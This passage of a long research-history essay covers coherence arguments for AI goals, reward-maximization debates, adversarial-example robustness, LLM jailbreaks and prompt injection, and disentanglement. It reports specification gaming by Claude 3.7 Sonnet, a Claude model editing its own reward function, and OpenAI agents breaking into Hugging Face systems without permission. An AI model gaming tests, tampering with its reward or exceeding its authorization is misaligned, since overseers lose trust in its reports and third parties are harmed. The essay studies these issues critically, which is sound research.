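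Soares did not know whether the 2017 projects failed because MIRI carried them out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. The General Problem Solver left a similar uncertainty. Outsiders are in a worse position to judge MIRI's case because they can't read most of the work. MIRI at least made a deliberate bet against the field's main method when it chose to avoid gradient descent, and it scaled back that bet after about four years.

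In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. In its end-of-year update that December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

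MIRI did not withdraw the founding picture. It complained that the alignment field, MIRI included, had made little progress, and that most other researchers worked on questions that missed or assumed away the main difficulties. A commenter on the January update read this history differently, roughly estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, and thought that slow progress under one set of concepts was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

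The programme was small by the standards of AI research. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. MIRI (2024) reports annual spending of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, and the 2017 projects took much of its attention in the first two of those years. If Agent Foundations was misdirected, it directly diverted a few million dollars a year and the time of a few unusual mathematicians. The indirect harm could be larger, because for many years few other people worked on the subject and MIRI's view of it shaped how newcomers thought.

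### Whether coherence implies a goal

In 2018 Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, challenged the step from intelligence to goals. He showed that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function, as long as the function can score whole histories and not only outcomes. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and a the agent's next action. Then define

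U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's program would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step because it always does what its program does. Any other behaviour scores less.

Consider a robot that starts with an apple. Twice in a row, somebody offers to exchange its fruit for a penny, a pear for an apple or an apple for a pear. The robot's program always accepts. These are the four possible histories:

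| First offer | Second offer | Total utility | What the robot has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swap | 2 | An apple, two pence less |
| Swap | Keep | 1 | A pear, one penny less |
| Keep | Swap | 1 | A pear, one penny less |
| Keep | Keep | 0 | An apple, no money lost |

The robot pays two pence to get back its apple. It achieves the highest possible utility if we treat it as valuing swapping, even though its behavior looks plainly incoherent. An observer who worked out this utility function would learn nothing about the robot beyond what was already clear from its program. Such a simple program can be described as a utility maximizer, but it wouldn't start acquiring computers or resisting shutdown.

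As the last column of the table shows, the coherence argument needs an assumption about what the robot cares about. If the robot cares only about what it has at the end, and prefers more money to less, then two swaps are worse than none. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes this kind of assumption explicit by assigning value only to the state of the world at some final time. Coherence therefore becomes informative once there is reason to think that an AI cares about outcomes, but the theorem can't provide that reason. Shah did not deny that such a reason might exist, and he treated whether people are likely to build goal-directed AIs as a separate question.

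Other researchers accepted the logic but thought Shah had missed something. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called the argument technically sound but maintained that coherence and goals were still connected in an important way. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) proposed one such connection. It argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason, by its own standards, to remove the inconsistency, so coherence may push agents towards goal-directed behaviour even if it doesn't guarantee it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also conceded that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, then considered what would happen if AIs tended to become more coherent.

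Defenders of the founding picture reply more concretely that developers train AIs by grading results, which would weed out a robot that kept paying to end up where it started. The AIs that remain should behave increasingly as if they had consistent preferences about outcomes. This seems to be the best argument for the picture, but its main premise is that developers reward results. If they rewarded something else, the conclusion might not follow.

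*There are no coherence theorems* disputes a different step. It argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility or else risk pursuing a dominated strategy, which never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed their four conditions, so their theorem can't show that an agent that violates one of them will lose anything.

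Completeness is the condition most open to doubt. Somebody might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to its offer. This person isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would prefer law once it paid £100 more. They need not lose money either, provided they never accept an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. An objector in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful AI without it. Part of the disagreement was only about which theorems should be called "coherence theorems".

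It is hard to establish how many people believed the mistaken version. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical assessment of Yudkowsky's record, originally counted his use of coherence arguments against him. After commenters pointed out a more favourable reading, its author wanted to add caveats or drop the example. On one such reading, Yudkowsky took a goal-directed agent as given and used the theorems to describe how it would choose. Readers could still conclude that mathematics alone had shown superintelligent AI to be dangerous.

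### Whether training produces a reward maximizer

Modern AI developers train their systems instead of writing utility functions for them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and a reward signal determines how training changes it. Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to treat this reward as the AI's utility function.

One of the simplest training rules, REINFORCE, shows what he had in mind. If a network with weights w takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the rule changes each weight by

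w ← w + η R ∂ log π(a | s)/∂w,

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action and η is again the step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a larger reward makes the change bigger. R appears in the rule that changes the network, but the network itself need not contain any representation of R. TurnTrout, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives the example of an AI rewarded for putting away rubbish. Training may strengthen whatever made it recognise and pick up rubbish, and so produce an AI that seeks rubbish and is indifferent to reward.

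Turner later said he should have limited the claim from the start to "model-free" methods such as REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that these methods learn which actions work without learning to predict their consequences. The limited claim would not cover programs that look ahead for high-scoring results, as AlphaZero does when it searches for winning moves. However, even a model-free method can produce something similar inside the network. A participant in the same discussion describes a task in which the best option occasionally changes. A network trained with REINFORCE might learn to switch after five failures because that is how much evidence it takes to conclude that a change has probably happened. It would then act as a reward-maximizing reasoner would, although nobody programmed it to reason about rewards. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*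 calls Turner's claims true and important but prefers a narrower version.

Turner had supplied some of the mathematics behind the founding picture. In 2021 he and his colleagues published theorems on when the best policy for a reward function keeps options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among three others. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so carrying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. The theorems extend this reasoning to much more complicated settings.

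People cited these results as evidence that trained AIs would seek power, but Turner objected. The theorems describe optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible. Training may not find an optimal policy, and it doesn't draw goals at random from a distribution. His objection has some force because the reading he rejected made his own work look more important.

### What the picture got right, and what it didn't

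Defenders of the early utility-maximizer picture argue that it identified dangers before anyone could observe them. Yudkowsky, Soares and others hold that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to protect its goals and acquire resources, almost whatever those goals are. If they are right, waiting for a system that showed this clearly could have meant waiting too long. Their critics at Open Philanthropy gave them credit for this part of the work, noting in the 2016 review that MIRI had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. The funder's advisers broadly agreed that this deserved some support.

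Even an early warning must eventually be tested against evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on theory that no observation could refute. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their complaint is fair about predictions that apply only to superintelligence. But weaker agents that plan well enough should also have the instrumental subgoals, and researchers can look for them.

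Researchers have found many cases of what Alex Turner (TurnTrout), in a later essay on his 2022 claims, calls specification gaming. A model asked to write a program may type in the answers that the tests expect instead of writing code that computes them. Turner reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, did this quite often. These cases support the old warning that a system can satisfy a stated goal without doing what people wanted. They are much weaker evidence that models value reward for its own sake, since a model can learn to cheat on tests without valuing the score it receives in training.

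An Anthropic experiment came closer to testing that claim. The company gradually gave a Claude model opportunities to game its tasks, ending with a chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, which supports Turner's view. But the experiment measured only tampering, and a model could choose actions for the sake of reward without editing its reward function. Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably for that motive. He has also dropped one of his original arguments, that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

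Language models have also weakened the assumption that specifying a goal must be extremely hard. Developers can give them instructions in ordinary language or train them on human preferences instead of writing a utility function for everything people value. Turner says that alignment and corrigibility now seem much easier to him than they did in mid-2022. This supports the critics, but defenders distinguish between understanding an instruction and caring about what it describes, and good behaviour in a conversation can't settle whether a model cares. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) argues that no publicly known training method reliably gives a model preferences about the world itself instead of about the information it receives.

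In 2026, the evidence began to include agents that exceeded their authorization outside the laboratory. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so without permission because it was useful for their task, and nobody had to give them a separate desire to break into computers. The incident supports the founding picture on one important point, instrumental subgoals, and is evidence against dismissing them as armchair theory.

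The break-in fits the critics' account equally well in other respects. No coherence theorem is needed to explain why such agents pursue results, because developers train them to complete long tasks. An agent can also pursue one task relentlessly without having a goal that lasts beyond it. Stronger evidence for the full utility-maximizer picture would be an agent that pursued the same unassigned aim across many unrelated tasks and resisted attempts to train that aim away. If increasingly capable agents overstepped their instructions but readily accepted correction, that would support Shah and Turner.

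The mathematical programme should be judged separately, because an accurate warning about instrumental subgoals doesn't make the work on Löb's theorem useful. The most capable AIs are now built with deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers expected Agent Foundations to help least. No developer is known to rely on a solution to the self-trust problem to keep a deployed model safe. The results could still become useful if AIs begin to design their successors with little human involvement, which is the situation MIRI set out to study.

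## Small image perturbations as the test of machine learning security, 2013 to 2026

### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a neural network had recognised correctly and altered them so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. The network then labelled every one of the altered photographs they displayed an ostrich. To find the alterations, the researchers chose an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network f give that label:

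minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each pixel value treated as a coordinate. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise reduced accuracy much less than adversarial changes did. A network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly when they were so noisy that people could barely read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Some adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely different images.

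Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small perturbations can fool neural networks because the networks behave roughly like a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can increase this total by raising every value with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount. If there are n values and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.03 the total rises by about 9, although no value changes by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

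Both papers treated the errors as evidence that networks with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts people thought they had, and neither was mainly about security. Security researchers had a separate, older literature on attackers who disguise spam and malicious software, and Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks on neural networks earlier in 2013.

### The norm ball and the training objective

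Szegedy and his co-authors looked for the smallest change that worked. Later papers fixed the size of the change in advance and asked how often an attacker could succeed within it. This turned the discovery into a game with a score. The attacker receives an image x and may submit any image in the set

B(x, ε) = {x + δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i},

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the image. Researchers call this set a norm ball of radius ε, although under this particular rule, the max norm, it has the shape of a cube. The defender wins if the network labels the submitted image correctly.

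The usual radius for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. A value of 100 can become any of the 17 whole numbers from 92 to 108. Each photograph has 3,072 values, so it has more than 10³⁷⁷⁹ permitted versions if none of its values is near 0 or 255.

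Goodfellow and his co-authors justified a limit of this kind by the precision of digital images. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes too small for a camera to record. The limit also spared researchers from asking a person to label every altered image, which is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, they can copy the label from the original.

The max norm was better suited than ordinary distance to copying an image's label to nearby images. Goodfellow (2018) compared the two on MNIST in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture summary. By ordinary distance, harmless random noise moved one digit by 4.8, while the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart. By the max norm, the noise measured 0.3 and the closest pair were 0.76 apart, so a ball around a digit could include the noise without reaching a different digit. Goodfellow wanted the ball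 to be as large as possible without changing the correct label, and said many people wrongly thought the changes had to be imperceptible.

The best-known defence came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They proposed to train networks by solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the size of the error, and E for the average over labelled images. The inner problem is the attacker's, which is to find the permitted change that causes the largest error. The outer problem is the defender's, which is to choose weights that keep even this error small. In practice, training alternates between the two:

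1. Start at a random point in the ball around a training image.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and pull back any pixel that has left the ball.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network does better on the altered image.

This is called adversarial training. Steps 1 to 3 are not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, it kept ending at errors of similar size, which suggested that much worse images were hard to find. Under their strongest attack, their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly, and their MNIST network more than 89%.

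They had security in mind from the first page, where they mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They wrote that their results suggested that "secure neural networks are within reach", and they invited others to attack the two networks.

### Whether real attackers stay inside the ball

A year later Goodfellow co-authored a severe critique of the research he had helped to start. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) surveyed papers that proposed defences against small perturbations. Well over fifty used essentially the same rules, under which the attacker received a random image and could change it only within a norm ball. Many of the papers called such attacks a serious danger to deployed systems, but they seldom named a system where an attacker would have to obey these rules. Gilmer and his colleagues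 looked for one and found no convincing example.

One of their own examples is a pirate who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The streaming site uses a machine learning system to detect copies, so the pirate has to alter the video until the system no longer recognises it. The alterations can be obvious, because viewers watching for free will put up with a cropped picture or a large border if they can still follow the fight. Pirates already do this, and some film a television screen. A detector that resisted every change of up to 8/255 per pixel might still miss all of these copies.

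The examples that defence papers did give were little more convincing. Several papers described an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Such an attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Malware writers have no reason to make small changes to a randomly chosen program, since they can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its job.

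The ball was also a poor description of the changes people fail to notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this mattered using the MNIST network from Mądry's group, which nobody had broken within the limits on image changes it was designed to withstand. When they altered only the background and left the digit legible, the network classified 0% of the images correctly. They also drew a straight line across each image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically needed about six attempts to cause an error. MNIST is a very simple benchmark, and the network's designers had never claimed it would resist such changes, but the pirate in the streaming example would be free to make them.

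According to the critique, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly on the metric and did not seem to carry over to other problems. In his lecture that year, Goodfellow called the problem "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", a comparison Kronrod had made for chess. He considered it useful for basic research because it was clear and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical security.

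These accounts of the original aim date from four years later, when the game's limits were already apparent. The 2014 paper partly supports them, since it describes copying labels from nearby points and says little about who might attack a network or why. Other researchers later made the stronger security claims. On this evidence, the toy problem was a reasonable start, and the mistake came when people presented progress on it as progress in security.

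Goodfellow disagreed with parts of the critique. His co-authors argued that a defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary images should usually count as less secure, because an attacker can exploit those mistakes too. He replied that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. An attacker can use a simple formula to find an adversarial example for most undefended networks in a single step. He also thought that small perturbations were still a good subject for basic research, which might help security later.

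Critics inside the field objected early and proposed that researchers begin with an attack that people actually carry out, as a team studying spam had done when it built a filter against deliberately misspelled words. Their argument is weaker because they had failed to find a scenario that needed the rule but had not shown that none existed, and they described their own scenarios as sketches.

### Defences that failed on re-evaluation

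Even researchers who accepted the rules had trouble telling whether a defence worked. A defence is supposed to be scored by the network's accuracy on the worst image in each ball, but computing that exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore report accuracy under the attacks they have tried, which makes a defence look better than it is if those attacks are weak.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker who knew everything about the network. The new attacks defeated six defences completely and a seventh partly, under each paper's own rules. Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gilmer and his co-authors counted 18 defences that this paper and two earlier re-evaluations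 had shown to be weaker than reported.

Published defences continued to fail after the warning. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated another thirteen from three leading conferences. By then, adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, were a standard test. The thirteen papers had attempted such tests but still overestimated how well their defences worked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this testing could not be fully automated.

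This is a large amount of failed work, but the totals do not give a failure rate because the re-evaluators did not choose defences at random. The perturbation ball's lack of realism cannot explain the failures, since the attackers stayed inside it. More realistic rules might have made weak evaluations harder to expose. The existing rules were at least precise enough for an outsider to show that a specific claim was false.

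*RobustBench* (2020) made comparisons more uniform by introducing a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024 and tested at a radius of 8/255. In the March 2026 results that *Auto-ART* (2026) reproduces, a network published in 2021 classifies 66.10% of images correctly under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a larger network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) first. There has clearly been progress since the 46% of 2017, probably more than the figures suggest, because AutoAttack is a demanding test.

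The defense lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 2021 network classifies 88.74% of them correctly, compared with 95% for the undefended network that Athalye and colleagues trained in 2018. An attacker who submits ordinary photographs until one is misclassified would need about 9 attempts on average against the defended network, compared with about 20 against the undefended one.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction p of inputs are adversarial, a network's overall accuracy is

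(1 − p) × (accuracy on ordinary images) + p × (accuracy under attack).

The defended network is about 6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. If the undefended network misclassifies every adversarial image, the defended one is 66 points more accurate on those, so it is the better choice only if p exceeds about 9%. Goodfellow gave a similar figure, 7.1%, for one defence on ImageNet. Both calculations treat all errors as equally costly and assume that attackers stay inside the ball. A bank might accept many ordinary errors to prevent one expensive fraud, but the fraudster could also use a larger change than the ball allows.

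### The case for keeping the ball

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defended the framing in detail. They called resistance to small changes a "minimal requirement" for models in security-critical applications. Such resistance does not establish that a network is secure, but an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails against small changes also fails against the stronger attacker.

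The argument is sound for attackers who control every pixel, but Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that many real attackers do not. It is a weaker guide to where researchers should spend their time. A pirate who can evade a detector by cropping the picture can keep streaming even if the detector is no longer vulnerable to tiny changes. A security team with a limited budget would have good reason to deal with cropping first.

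Another argument for the norm ball is that anyone can check whether an image lies inside it, and researchers can prove theorems about it. It is crude, but nobody has formally defined "looks the same to a person". A researcher could train a second network to judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

Those proofs offer a way out of the cycle of broken defences. A network is certified at an image if a proof shows that no change within the ball alters its answer. One method limits how sensitive the network is to changes in the image. Suppose the winning label leads the runner-up by a score of g, and moving the image by one unit of distance can reduce that lead by at most K. Then no change smaller than g/K can overturn the answer. With a lead of 2 and a K of 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can overturn it, whether the change comes from a known attack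 or one not yet invented.

In certified training, developers build such a guarantee into the training objective, so that the network learns to have large leads and low sensitivity. The proportion of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on accuracy against any attack inside the ball, and accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound. A large gap between these bounds leaves the network's worst-case accuracy uncertain.

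Certifying a network only after training can be slow. Mangal and his co-authors cite methods that needed up to five minutes per image to reach a verdict on at most 80% of images, even for a small network. They therefore prefer certified training, which permits much faster checks. They also argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in theory. If images from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap, so some function can label everything in every ball correctly, though training still has to find it.

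Several of these researchers develop certification methods themselves, so they have a stake in the answer. They acknowledge, however, that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences. The paper cites an estimate that the literature on adversarial robustness would exceed 8,000 papers by 2024. That total includes much more than work on norm balls, but it suggests how large the field became while its effect on practice remained unclear.

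Some of the framing's benefits went beyond defending against small image perturbations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, used the experience of broken defences to write a guide to testing new ones. They wrote that most proposed defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect". The framing also produced certified training. Mangal and his co-authors also cite work linking robustness to more interpretable predictions and to networks that adapt better to new tasks.

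The main disagreement is about how well defences against small perturbations work against other kinds of change. Gilmer et al. cited evidence that the MNIST defence failed against small changes measured in other ways. Mangal et al. cited later studies in which robustness to perturbations within a size limit improved robustness to perturbations outside it. They also pointed out that the same mathematics can cover rotations if the limit applies to the angle instead of the pixels. Both groups can be right about different defences. A useful experiment for stopping video piracy would be to train a detector against small perturbations and test it on pirated videos. Gilmer et al. knew of no work under the standard rules that had tried to secure a real system.

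### What replaced the ball for language models

Researchers in the field have since moved much of their attention to language models. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. They say that robustness inside a norm ball remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and fear that another decade could produce even less. Two of the paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had led the 2020 re-evaluation.

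One of the new problems is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers want it to refuse. Jailbreaks are harder to evaluate than altered photographs, for which a computer can check whether the change was small enough and whether the label was wrong. Someone has to decide whether the model's answer to a jailbreak was harmful, and no natural limit separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it makes mistakes and may be open to attack. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

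Rando and colleagues therefore see the clarity of the old framing as a virtue, because it let researchers compare methods, search for attacks automatically and find out when a defence had failed. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding look for similarly well-defined problems in language models. They also accept research on real but poorly defined dangers when the potential harm is clear, and ask authors to state which kind of work they are doing. Gilmer's group had asked for much the same in 2018.

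The paper also considers a more hopeful explanation, that progress looks slower because the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security. It responds that researchers who cannot solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving broader ones. That is a good reason to expect the broader problems to be hard, but it does not show that solving a limited problem would help with them, which is the long-standing doubt about the norm ball.

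A few problems may be both realistic and clearly measurable. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. If the attacker wants the agent to send an email, a researcher can check whether the email was sent. Rando and his co-authors note that some test environments already measure success this way, but that adding new tasks to them takes a lot of work and the environments are still simulations.

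## Disentangled representations and out-of-distribution detection, 2013 to 2025

Critics say that researchers in two other areas of machine learning posed questions that were impossible to answer with the information they allowed themselves. Disentanglement research tried to identify the real factors underlying unlabelled data. Out-of-distribution detection research tried to detect inputs unlike a classifier's training data, usually by examining how the classifier distinguishes between familiar inputs.

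### The search for true factors

A photograph of a car contains thousands of pixel values, but a few facts, such as the model of car, the viewing angle and the lighting, may explain most of the differences between such photographs. Researchers call these facts factors of variation. In 2013 Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent published a review of representation learning, in which a system learns to turn each input into a short list of useful numbers. They argued that the list should be disentangled, so that each number reflects one factor. A change in the lighting would then alter only one number.

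Researchers expected disentangled representations to be easier to interpret and to let later systems learn new tasks from fewer examples. In the unsupervised version of the problem, the system learns from images alone, without labels for the factors.

Most of the leading methods adapted the variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. An encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q over a short list of numbers z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. A 2017 version called β-VAE trains both networks to maximise

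E[log p(x | z)] − β D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. D measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution p(z) in which the numbers are independent. A β above 1 increases the penalty for this distance. Researchers hoped that numbers pushed towards independence would turn out to be the real factors.

### Why the data cannot pick the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence is not enough. The simplest case has two factors, say an object's size z₁ and its brightness z₂, which are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

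u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u² + v². So u and v are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. On a graph, the data form a round cloud that looks the same when rotated.

Two programs can draw the same pictures from different inputs. One uses its inputs, z₁ and z₂, as size and brightness. The other takes u and v, computes size as (u + v)/√2 and brightness as (u − v)/√2, and then draws in the same way. Both programs produce every picture with the same probability. But increasing size by 1 changes both u and v by about 0.71, so a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. Collecting more pictures doesn't help identify which program drew them, because both programs predict them equally well.

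The example uses normal distributions for simplicity, but the theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. If size and brightness were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cloud would be square and a rotation would show. To avoid this, one can convert each factor to a normal variable with the same percentiles, rotate, and convert back. The new variables are still independent and evenly spread, but each mixes size with brightness.

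Despite the theorem, a method can succeed on real data if its inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, happens to favour the true axes. Anyone who seeks true factors without labels has to rely on such a bias, including those who later used sparse autoencoders inside language models. Locatello and colleagues asked researchers to state their biases openly. They also acknowledged that the result would not surprise specialists in nonlinear independent component analysis, a neighbouring field where Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a similar result in 1999, 14 years before the 2013 review.

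### More than 12,000 models

Existing methods might still have had the right biases in practice. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven sets of mostly simple, artificial images whose factors they knew. For each method, they tried six values of its main hyperparameter, a setting such as β that researchers choose before training. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of disentanglement.

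The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and hyperparameters together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with poor hyperparameters and a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with good hyperparameters and an unlucky seed.

Such variation would matter less if researchers could identify a good run, but the measures of disentanglement require knowledge of the true factors. When those factors are unknown, researchers could reuse the best setting from a labelled data set. This did at least as well as picking a model at random in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement also changed. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilt its images, were not a reliable guide either.

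The experiment also showed that training made the numbers uncorrelated when researchers drew them at random from the encoder's distribution. In practice, however, people use that distribution's average, and for most methods the averages became more correlated as the penalty increased.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably let later systems learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues were cautious about this result because models that are not reliably disentangled are a poor test of how useful disentanglement is. They had also fixed the six settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended study of over 14,000 models, found that the measures did not always agree on which representations were disentangled, which is a problem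 of construct validity as well as of method.

### Pairs of images as a way out

The field responded quickly by shifting towards weak supervision, which gives the system some information about the factors but not full labels. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) already described this shift in October 2019.

One form of weak supervision uses pairs of images that share some factors, such as two frames from a video of a robot arm. If only an object's size changes between two images, z₁ changes and z₂ stays the same on the true axes, but both u and v change on the rotated axes. A method that favors axes on which few numbers change can therefore reject the rotated ones.

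Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that under certain assumptions, knowing how many factors changed between two images, but not which ones, is enough to learn a disentangled representation. Their practical method estimates this number. It compares the encoder's output for the two images, treats the values that differ least as shared, and averages them. After training more than 15,000 models on five data sets, one of them photographs of a real robot, they reported that the method worked reliably and that the representations helped with several later tasks. The proof assumes unlimited data and a fixed number of changes, so much of the evidence for the practical method comes from the experiments.

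From this history, unsupervised disentanglement looks like a short detour. Much of the earlier work had used some supervision, most of the methods in the 2018 study were a year or two old, and the method for pairs is a small modification of β-VAE. Some researchers had also found uses for the original representations, for example in fairness and visual reasoning. Locatello and his co-authors doubted that disentanglement explained why some of the earlier applications had worked.

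### Confidence as a test of novelty

A classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten labels to anything, including a picture of something else. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) worried that such systems fail silently. Their example was a medical program that makes confident diagnoses when it should ask for a doctor's help, and they presented the problem as one of AI safety.

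Their baseline uses numbers that the classifier already produces. The network computes a score sₖ for each class k and converts the scores to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The baseline flags an input as unfamiliar if the largest probability is below some threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel knew that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence. When they gave their digit classifier random noise, it assigned its answer an average probability of 91%. But the baseline requires only that the probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

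The AUROC measures this without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. A classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes reached 95% when the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes. The AUROC was only 75% for online discussions on topics left out of training, and 61% for a grammar program trained on newspapers and tested on blog posts.

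Hendrycks and Gimpel hoped others would beat the baseline, and some soon did on particular tests. ODIN, the method in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), reduced the share of unfamiliar images missed from 34.7% to 4.3% when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. But *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the 2016 baseline as "nontrivial to surpass" for general use.

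### The charge that classifiers answer another question

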